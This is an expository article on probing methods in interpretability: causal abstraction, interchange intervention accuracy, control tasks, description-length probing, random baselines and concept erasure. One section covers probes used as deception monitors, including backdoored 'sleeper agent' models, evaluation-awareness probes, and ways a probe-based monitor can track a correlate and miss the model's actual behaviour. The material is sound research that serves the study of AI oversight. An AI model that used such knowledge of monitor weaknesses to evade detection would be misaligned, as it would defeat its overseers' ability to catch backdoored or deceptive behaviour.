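# Faithfulness of probing methods: whether a probe reads the variables a neural network uses, and tests on compiled transformers

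## Probes, causal variables and what faithfulness means

A probe is a small model, usually a linear classifier, trained to predict a property from a neural network's internal activations. If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the activations contain that information in some form. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) dates the first probes to around 2015, in natural language processing, and describes their spread to vision and reinforcement learning. Early work looked for linguistic properties such as parts of speech or sentence length. Later work has looked for higher-stakes properties, such as whether a statement is true or whether a model is acting on a hidden backdoor.

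High probe accuracy shows that a property can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A probing method is faithful to the extent that the properties it finds are variables the network computes with. This is hard to check on an ordinary trained network because nobody knows beforehand what those variables are. Researchers are therefore interested in compiled transformers, whose weights they construct from a known program instead of learning them from data.

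### Transformers and activations

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

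A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

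Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering the layer and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the earlier parts have added. A location is a layer and a token position, and an activation is the vector at one location for a given input.

Nothing clears the residual stream between layers, so a quantity that layer 2 adds is still there at layer 20, even if no layer ever reads it, unless a layer in between happens to cancel it. Barez and colleagues describe such quantities as left over from earlier processing, and a probe can detect them as easily as anything else in the stream.

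### Training a probe

The researcher first chooses a property and labels a set of inputs with it. The network runs on those inputs with its own weights frozen, and the researcher records the activation at one location for each. The probe then learns to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where h is the activation, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction (for a classifier, into probabilities). Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error on the labelled examples. The score that counts is accuracy on held-out inputs, which played no part in the training. When a probe does well on those, the property is decodable at that location.

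For a yes-or-no property, W can be a single vector, which defines a direction in activation space. The probe measures how far an activation lies along that direction and compares the result with a threshold. This is why people often say they have found "the truth direction" or "the refusal direction" in a model.

This procedure doesn't use the network's output, so deleting every layer after the chosen location would not change the probe's accuracy.

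### Causal models and interchange interventions

Testing whether a network uses a property requires a hypothesis about the computation that is precise enough to predict the effect of interfering with it. A causal model provides such a hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. Input variables depend on no other variables, output variables have none that depend on them, and the rest are intermediate variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and recomputing every variable that depends on it.

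*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three digits. One hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, with the intermediate variable S = a + b. An interchange intervention can distinguish such a network from one that computes a + (b + c), even though the two give the same answer on every input.

On the base input (1, 2, 3), the causal model has S = 3 and outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), it has S = 9. If we rerun the base input with S set to 9, the third digit is still 3, so the model outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

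The experimenter then does the same to the network. They run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation at the location supposed to carry a + b. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the activation at that location with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers finish. An output of 12 agrees with the hypothesis, an output of 6 means the swap made no difference, and an output of 15 would suggest that the location carries the whole sum.

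One such test proves little. With these particular digits, a location that carried b + c would also give 12 (1 + 11), and so would one that carried a + c (2 + 10). Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) separates them, because a + b still predicts 12 while the other two predict 15. So experimenters run many pairs and report the share that come out as predicted, the interchange intervention accuracy or IIA. In a notation close to that of Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, the IIA of a variable V is

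$$\mathrm{IIA}(V) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x')\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{V\leftarrow x'}(x) = H_{V\leftarrow x'}(x)\,\big]$$

D is the set of base–source pairs (x, x′). H is the causal model's output on x when V takes the value it has on x′. N is the network's output on x when the activation aligned with V comes from the run on x′. The bracket equals 1 if H and N agree and 0 otherwise.

An IIA of 1 means that the network matched the causal model on every pair. For a variable with two values, Lu and colleagues put chance at 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor score. The score also depends on which pairs are tested. With source (2, 1, 9), the sum a + b is 3 again and the prediction is still 6, so a network that never read the location would match it anyway. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues concentrated on pairs where the swap should change the output. If every base is its own source, IIA equals the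 network's ordinary accuracy.

High accuracy on the task does not guarantee high IIA. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) describes a network that answers every input correctly but departs from the causal model under some swaps. Sometimes IIA is low because the swaps target the wrong part of the activations. In one example from the paper, two units together hold two variables perfectly, but on axes rotated by 20 degrees, so overwriting either unit disturbs both variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles such cases by learning which subspace of the activations to swap.

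### Four claims about a probe

Papers that report a successful probe often slide between four claims:

1. The property is decodable at the location, meaning that a probe predicts it there on held-out inputs.
2. The location affects the output, meaning that overwriting or deleting the activation there changes what the network outputs.
3. The network uses the property at the location. Later layers read it there, and changing its value changes the output in the way the causal model prescribes.
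4. The probe's direction is the one that carries the property, so that the part of the activation the probe reads is also the part the later layers read.

Probe accuracy is evidence only that a variable can be decoded from a network's activations, not that the network uses it. An appendix to Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three digits i, j and k, and its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit decodes i + j without error, but this is a false alarm because the network does not use that variable.

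The output of the same network depends entirely on its middle unit. A linear probe can also partly decode i + j from this unit, accounting for two thirds of the variance in i + j if the digits are independent and uniformly distributed. But copying the unit's value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives an output of 15, whereas the output would be 12 if the unit carried i + j. Someone who trained a probe on this unit, then deleted the unit and saw the output collapse, would have evidence that i + j is decodable there and that the unit matters, but would be wrong to conclude that the network uses i + j there.

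Larger networks show the same gap between decoding and intervention. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences built from quantifiers, negations and modifiers. One intermediate variable in their causal model is the logical relation between the two object noun phrases. Probes could decode this relation at nearly all the locations examined, even after correcting for what the probe could have memorised. Interchange interventions succeeded at only a few locations, the best of them in the fourth layer. The network may still use the relation at some of the other locations. If it holds the relation in several places, swapping one copy may have no effect even though the later layers read all of them.

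The opposite error is a miss, where a probe fails to decode a variable that the network does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports evidence of both errors in vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layers, a probe can accurately decode the count from the activations at image patches that contain objects, but replacing those activations has little effect on the output. This is a clear false alarm. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those patches does affect the output, but a probe decodes the count from them only weakly. This result is harder to classify because the probe was given one randomly chosen patch at a time, and a single patch may well carry something like "there is an object here", which a later layer adds up across patches. In that case, the network had not yet computed the count, so the probe's weak result was correct,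 and the experiment shows only that the location matters.

The claim about direction can fail even when the other three hold. Suppose two coordinates of an activation always contain the same number and the later layers read only the first. A probe that puts all its weight on the second coordinate is perfectly accurate, but editing the activation along the probe's direction doesn't change the network's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in practice. Probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target but failed causal tests. On a toy transformer, they failed even when the data covered every case. Probes fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, had directions close to those that DAS found. More data would not have helped the least-squares probes, because their squared error was already as low as it could be.

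### What "faithful" means for a probe

The term "faithfulness" comes from the wider literature on explaining models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. To illustrate the risk, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

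Under this definition, a faithful probe targets a variable that the network uses at that location and reads it from the directions that carry it. A probe's accuracy is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because it usually measures agreement with human-provided labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by such labels because they reflect what people think the model ought to be doing.

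They also argue that strict faithfulness will probably never be found, and that researchers should measure degrees of it, for particular tasks or particular regions of the input space. IIA is one such measure, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it as its faithfulness metric. An IIA score applies only to a particular causal model, location and set of input pairs, so a probe may be faithful in one layer and unfaithful ten layers later, even when its accuracy is the same in both.

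Faithfulness has two other common meanings. A circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task, is faithful to the degree that it reproduces the whole network's behaviour on that task. It could do this even if nobody knew what variables it computes. A chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, is faithful if the steps in the text are the ones that led to the answer. This tests the model's own account rather than a researcher's reading of its activations.

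### Probes as detectors of truthfulness and deception

The distinction matters when people use a probe as a detector. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight Google model. The study broke the probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's output,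 so a monitor built on this probe could report a change when the model's behaviour had hardly changed.

Barez and colleagues make a serious case that a safety filter can flag dangerous behaviour using information that is present in the network, whether or not the network uses it. Their example is "sleeper agent" models, which researchers had trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear probe was built from generic contrasts, such as answering yes or no to a question about doing something dangerous, without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It still picked out the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99% (100% is perfect separation, 50% is guessing).

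The explanation offered for that success, however, is that the triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many different directions would have separated them. The result is therefore weak evidence that the probe had found anything to do with danger, and a model that acquired its bad behaviour in another way might not show so wide a gap. A probe that reads a correlate of deception that the model doesn't use works only while the correlation lasts. It is more likely to work on new inputs if it reads a variable the deception depends on, at least where the same mechanism produces the deception. Barez and colleagues list evaluating alignment or safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes, but they accept using probes for early detection and triage.

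Sharkey and colleagues take a similar view. They allow that a merely correlated signal may sometimes be enough, if the correlation holds on the inputs the probe will run on, but they warn that activations have so many dimensions that spurious correlations are easy to find. They recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept, then testing those hypotheses, chiefly by intervening on the network.

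## Why an accurate probe can mislead, and what controls can rule out

A probe can be accurate on held-out inputs and still misrepresent the network. It may compute the property itself from other information in the activation, or it may rely on a different variable that correlates with the property. Even when a probe reads the right variable, its direction can differ from the one along which the network wrote that variable. A probe can also miss a variable that the network depends on. Most of these errors have a matching control, which is easy to run because it needs only activations and labels.

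### A strong probe can compute the property itself

Suppose one coordinate of an activation holds a whole number n between 1 and 1,000, and the network does nothing with n except copy it to the output. A linear probe cannot tell from n whether it is prime, but a large neural network used as a probe can, because it can memorise which of the 1,000 values are prime. "n is prime" would then count as decodable, even though only the probe computes it.

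Information theory makes the point general. Write S for a sentence, R for the activations it produces and T for a property, such as the part of speech of one of its words. The information that R carries about T is their mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where H(T) is the entropy of T, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees R. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no function of a variable carries more information about T than the variable itself. Activations are a function of the sentence, so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R). A network can lose information about grammar but cannot add any.

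Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that it loses none either. Activations are long vectors of real numbers, and two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same ones. Some function therefore turns R back into S, and applying the inequality to that function gives I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S). The two results together leave only one possibility:

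$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

Their proof is about BERT, but it doesn't depend on BERT's training. The activations of a network with random weights carry just as much information about grammar, as long as no two sentences produce the same activations.

A probe's cross-entropy, its average error in bits, never falls below H(T | R) in expectation. Subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, to measure information, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however large. But a perfect probe would only measure how far sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about language and not about the network.

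They proposed measuring a difference instead. A control function c strips an activation of everything except the identity of the word, and the gain is what the full activation adds:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

One study trained large probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared the results with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five languages, and its largest gain was 8.8% of H(T), the entropy of the labels, in Korean. BERT did better in all eleven languages for the grammatical relations between words, by at most 12.2%, in English.

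Some of the measured part-of-speech gains were negative, such as −4.2% in Turkish, although a true gain cannot be. With the data they had, the probes extracted less information from BERT than from fastText. A real probe therefore partly measures how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that many people who prefer simple probes have this in mind, and they called for a rigorous definition of ease but did not offer one.

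How easily information can be extracted matters because the network's own components are also limited in what they can extract. An attention head or an MLP begins by multiplying the normalised residual stream by a fixed matrix, much as a linear probe does. Information that only a large network could extract is of little use to the next layer, at least in one step.

### Control tasks and selectivity

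Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and kept that label fixed wherever the word occurred. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can only get them right by learning a table from words to labels. This is a control task, and it yields a simple score:

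$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over. It consists of LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. These are the results for its first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
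| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the meaningless one, so its small advantage may well come from memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was then the most popular way of restraining probes, lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

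The choice is harder when the stronger probe is more accurate. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on. In the control task, a given word always attached to the same place: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A simple bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. Its higher accuracy on the real task could come from memorisation, or from information about sentence structure that the bilinear probe cannot read. Hewitt and Liang thought the second explained at least part of the gain.

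Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear part-of-speech probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained LSTM, the probe was nearly as accurate as on the second layer (96.3%) but much less selective (20.6), so it could rely much more on the identity of the word. Comparing accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

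Pimentel and colleagues criticised the control task because its ideal solution is a lookup table. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. The task also gives each word a single label, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic problem. Its probe, which works by prompting the pretrained model, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity, the gap between these two scores, it was the worst probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The activations encode word identity, which determines the random labels, so accuracy on the control task need not come entirely from the probe, as the method assumes. Hewitt and Liang's figures fit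 this objection, since the same linear probe, with the same capacity, has a selectivity of 20.6 on one network's activations and 31.4 on another's. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is strong or that the words are easy to recognise.

### Description length

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how much effort was needed to reach it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, sending a label would take one bit when the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.015 bits at 0.99. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

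One solution, the online code, never sends the probe. Alice sends the first block of labels with no compression, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything so far, and so on:

$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)}$$

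Here $B_j$ is the j-th of S blocks, $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, h are the activations, y are the labels, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe after training on all the blocks before $B_j$. Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples can encode the labels in every later block with few bits, while one that needs most of the data uses many bits on the early blocks.

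The alternative is the variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = D(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{m} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_w(y_m \mid h_m)}\Big]$$

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and $q_w$ is the probe with weights w. The first term measures how far β has moved from α, and it grows as the probe needs more precise and more unusual weights. The second term is the code length of the labels.

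On ELMo's layer 0, which holds word vectors without context, a standard probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). The online code length ranked the tasks correctly, at 173 kilobits for the real task and 302 for the control. On the next layer up, the accuracies were close (97.5% real, 91.9% control), but the code lengths were far apart (96 kilobits real, 515 control). The variational method also prunes the probe as it trains. On that same layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real task, but only to 272 and 260 for the control. Across ten probe sizes and shapes on layer 0, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases and code length in none.

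The objection from *Probing via Prompting* also applies to code length, because a control task is still only a lookup on word identity. However, researchers who use code length no longer have to pick a probe size by hand. Of the methods discussed here, it also comes closest to the measure of ease that Pimentel and colleagues wanted.

### Untrained networks

Random weights preserve information, so an untrained network is a natural baseline. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, ran the same probes on trained LSTMs and on an LSTM with random weights. With all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on parts of speech, and 8 points behind on supertags, a finer set of 1,327 grammatical labels. With 1% of the labelled data, the untrained network did worse than every trained one and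 worse than giving each word its most common tag.

They proposed that random weights mix information about the words together without removing it, so a probe with enough data can memorise which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. They checked this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones.

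Voita and Titov made the same comparison with code length, replacing ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. On the first layer, this change lowered part-of-speech accuracy from 97.8% to 95.7% and lengthened the online code from 192 to 294 kilobits. The trained network had the shorter code in 27 of 28 comparisons, which covered seven tasks, two layers and both kinds of code. The exception was on a task that tests whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

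Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used the baseline to separate what is decodable from what a network learned in pretraining. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, froze the layers, and had a linear probe pick out the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?". The score, F1, measures the overlap between the predicted words and the correct ones. With random layers it was between 24 and 26 out of 100, and with pretrained layers between 36 and 45. Fine-tuning the whole network brought it to between 45 and 66. They then placed the probe on a scale between the two:

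$$E = \frac{F1_{\text{frozen}} - F1_{\text{random}}}{F1_{\text{full}} - F1_{\text{random}}}$$

This was 0.60 for the smallest network and 0.47 for the largest. The input word vectors could still change while the probe trained, and this accounts for part of the absolute scores. They could also change in the random networks, so the gap between the two kinds of network is a fair comparison.

A single random network might be lucky or unlucky. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish, and it turns the baseline into a significance test. The experimenter runs the whole probing procedure on B networks with fresh random weights and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one:

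$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

T_obs is the probe's accuracy on the trained network, and T_b is its accuracy on the b-th random network. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. On film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

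A layer that fails this test may still contain the property. For example, much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word vectors at the input, and a random network carries it forward. If a layer passes, training has made the property easier to read at that point. This could be because later layers use the property, or because they use something else that resembles it.

### A correlated variable can stand in for the property

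Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h = (a, b), each equal to +1 or −1. The later layers read only a. In all the training data a = b, and someone trains a linear probe to predict b. Its output is w₁a + w₂b, and because a and b never differ, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects its error. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all fit perfectly. L2 regularisation penalises w₁² + w₂², which is 1 for the first two and ½ for the third, so it favours the third, and the probe for b puts half its weight on a.

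If the network writes a three times as strongly, so that h = (3a, b), the solution becomes (0.3, 0.1) and the probe outputs 0.9a + 0.1b. The probe is meant to read b but effectively reads a. It is perfect whenever a and b agree and wrong whenever they differ, and testing it on held-out data from the same source as the training data will never reveal the error.

Running the old probe on data in which a and b vary independently shows what it was reading. A new probe trained on this data learns the weights (0, 1), and its perfect accuracy shows that b can be decoded without relying on its correlation with a. Even so, this network does not use b, because no later layer reads it. The correlation can also make the result of an intervention misleading. Pushing the activation along the old probe's direction changes both a and b, so the output changes and the network appears to use b.

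Natural data often can't supply the separating cases. Many words occur in only one grammatical category, for instance, so a probe for the category may be recognising words. Researchers then fall back on a rival classifier that has access only to the suspected shortcut:

- *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which tracks moral distinctions in language models during pretraining, requires one of its probes to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points.
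- *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) tests probes for whether a prompt belongs to an evaluation or to real use, and compares them with classifiers that see only the prompt's length or its special tokens.

Control tasks can serve the same purpose if their random labels follow the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main results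 beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B, so position can't fully explain their performance.

Researchers who write their own inputs can design them to remove the shortcut. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for signs that a language model choosing a path through a small symbolic world also represents the paths it does not take. In an early version of the experiment, a probe could identify the chosen option and find the target by elimination. The repaired version used pairs of worlds with the same choice and the same remaining options, B and C. The route continues from B in one world and from C in the other, but the activations that identify B and C are identical in both. A decoder that relies only on what the two worlds share must give the same answer for both, so it is right at most half the time. The probe scored 0.521,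 indistinguishable from chance.

### The best direction for reading is not the direction of writing

A probe can read exactly the right variable and still point the wrong way. Let an activation be

$$h = y\,(1,0) + z\,(1,1)$$

where y = ±1 is the property and z is a nuisance, independent of y and larger, say normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. The network wrote y along the direction (1, 0). But the first coordinate is y + z, and a probe that reads only this coordinate gets the sign of y right about 63% of the time. The second coordinate is z alone. Subtracting it from the first leaves y, so the direction (1, −1) gives a perfect probe.

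Logistic regression, which looks for the best separation between two classes, will find (1, −1). Another common method averages the activations for each class and takes the difference. The nuisance averages out, leaving (2, 0), the direction along which the model writes the variable. This is one reason the two methods disagree in work on "truth directions" in language models, where the second is called mass-mean probing. Logistic regression can produce an accurate truth probe without finding the direction along which the model writes truth. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* also uses the difference of means.

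Editing an activation along the two directions has different effects. Adding (2, 0) to an activation with y = −1 changes y to +1 and leaves z alone. Adding (1, −1) also changes the probe's reading from −1 to +1, but it lowers z by 1, because (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1). If later layers use z, this edit has a side effect that the probe cannot detect.

The difference of means is not necessarily the faithful method, because a later layer that needs a clean value of y would, like the probe, have to read along (1, −1). A network can write a variable in one direction and read it in another, and activations alone do not show which direction it reads. The difference of means also depends on the nuisance z being balanced across the values of y. If z averages +0.5 when y = +1 and −0.5 when y = −1, the method returns (3, 1), while subtracting the second coordinate from the first still gives y exactly.

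Regularisation moves the answer as well. For a ridge probe with penalty λ, and with σ² for the variance of z, the direction works out as

$$w \propto (\sigma^2 + \lambda,\; -\sigma^2)$$

With no penalty this is (1, −1), and it turns towards (1, 0) as the penalty grows. That may partly explain why ridge probes passed causal tests that least-squares probes failed in *Pretty Linear Liars*.

The available controls for a probe's direction are weak. Training probes by several methods and comparing their directions shows whether they disagree, but not which direction the network reads. The study of evaluation awareness also drew random directions with the same statistics as the trained probe and scored them at the same layer. This guards against mistaking a probe for a good one when the classes lie so far apart that almost any direction separates them. But a probe can easily beat random directions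 and still point along (1, −1) when the network reads (1, 0).

### When a probe misses a variable

Linear probes miss anything that is stored nonlinearly. Suppose an activation consists of two independent values, p and q, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the property is whether p = q. The average activation is (0, 0) whether or not p and q agree, and no weighted sum of them separates the two cases well. A probe with one small hidden layer can separate them, and so can the MLP in the next transformer layer, so the network could be using a variable that a linear probe can't detect. An early study of a network trained on the board game Othello, which Sion cites, reported a nonlinear representation of the board.

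The variable may also be spread across many token positions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicts the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its activations on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy, slightly better than chance. An attention probe, which learns how to combine positions, reached 87.98%. The linear probe's result alone would have suggested that the answer was barely present.

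The stronger probe again raises the concern that a probe with enough capacity computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *Reasoning Theater* addresses this by training a copy of the attention probe on random labels, and the copy predicted the model's answer no better than chance. That result is weak evidence, because a probe trained on noise will fail to predict real answers whatever its capacity. Hewitt and Liang's control task does test capacity, because its labels follow a rule that also applies to held-out inputs, so a probe with enough capacity can succeed at it. Comparing the attention probe with the same probe on an untrained network, or with a classifier that reads only the text, would be more informative.

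A probe can also miss information because of how it was fitted. Sion's first experiment, with its method and criterion fixed in advance, scored 0.020 on pairs of worlds, while a baseline given only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. By the data-processing argument, an ideal probe on all of the activations would have done at least as well as the baseline, so the failure is more informative about this probe than about the model. Sion added positive controls to the later experiment, in which the same instrument must first find something known to be there. Passing them makes a null result more credible, but the result still shows only that this kind of probe found no sign of the representation at the places examined.

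### Predicting activations from properties

All these probes run from activations to a property. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, proposed going the other way. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts the activation from a set of properties. Its score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it fails to reproduce:

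$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

The researcher fits a regression once with every property and once with one left out. The rise in unexplained variance measures what that property contributes beyond the others.

Shen and colleagues applied this to wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes recovered the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, so comparing these accuracies doesn't show whether the model's activations are mostly about who is talking. In the encoding probe, leaving out the speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did. The order reversed in a version of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, leaving out the speaker raised the unexplained variance almost to 1 and leaving out the speech sounds hardly changed it, although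 an ordinary probe could still decode the sounds there.

The method also helps separate grammatical information from word identity, since the two overlap. In BERT and the speech models, removing grammatical features from the regression left more variance unexplained, even when it still included a vector for each word. Word identity therefore does not account for all of the grammatical information, though the word vectors contributed more than the grammatical features.

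Applied to h = y(1, 0) + z(1, 1), an encoding probe that includes both variables recovers the two directions of writing exactly, even when y and z are correlated. It cannot recover separate directions for a and b when a = b in all the data, and leaving out either one does not raise the unexplained variance, because the other replaces it. A variable's contribution to variance does not measure its importance. With the standard deviation of 3 used above, leaving out y raises the unexplained variance from 0 to 1/19, or about 5%, yet y could be the only variable the later layers use. Shen and colleagues state that their probe is observational and cannot establish what role a property plays in the model's computation. Its results also depend on which properties the researcher includes and how many numbers represent each one.

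### Why none of these controls shows use

Neither a probe's accuracy nor the results of these controls depend on the layers after the probed one. If two networks are identical up to the probed layer, but the next layer uses the property in only one of them, then selectivity, code length and the other scores are the same for both. In the three-digit network described earlier, a linear probe on the unused unit could pass every control in this section.

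How often this happens in practice depends on how much unneeded information real networks keep. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found a great deal. They showed pictures to three models that take both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene almost perfectly, including the number of other objects, which the question didn't mention. Probes given only the model's scores for "yes" and "no" recovered mainly things that affected the answer, such as noise in the image. The models were trained and the probes were simple, so excess capacity is unlikely to explain the result. The models may keep details that are unnecessary for the one-word answer in case a later question requires them.

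A failed control is therefore more informative than a passed one. If a probe does no better than a word list or a probe trained on a random network, we have little reason to think it has found anything the network learned. If it does much better, the network has made the property easy to decode, but later layers may not use it.

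## Removing or changing what a probe reads

The simplest way to test whether later layers use a property is to edit the activation at the probed location, run the rest of the network on the edited activation, and compare the output with that of the ordinary run. The probe's weights determine which part of the activation to edit, because they mark the part from which the probe reads the property.

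Concept erasure removes the information that lets a probe predict a property. A counterfactual edit changes an activation until the probe predicts a different value, such as plural instead of singular. Unlike an interchange intervention, neither method copies activations from a run on another input, so both can produce activations that no real input would.

### Iterative nullspace projection

For a linear probe that reads a single direction w, erasure takes one step:

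$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Afterwards w · h′ = 0, so the probe gives the same output for every input. The vectors with w · h = 0 form the probe's nullspace, and the formula projects h onto it. A new probe trained on the edited activations can often still predict the property using another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore keeps training new probes and projecting onto their nullspaces until no probe does appreciably better than always predicting the most common label.

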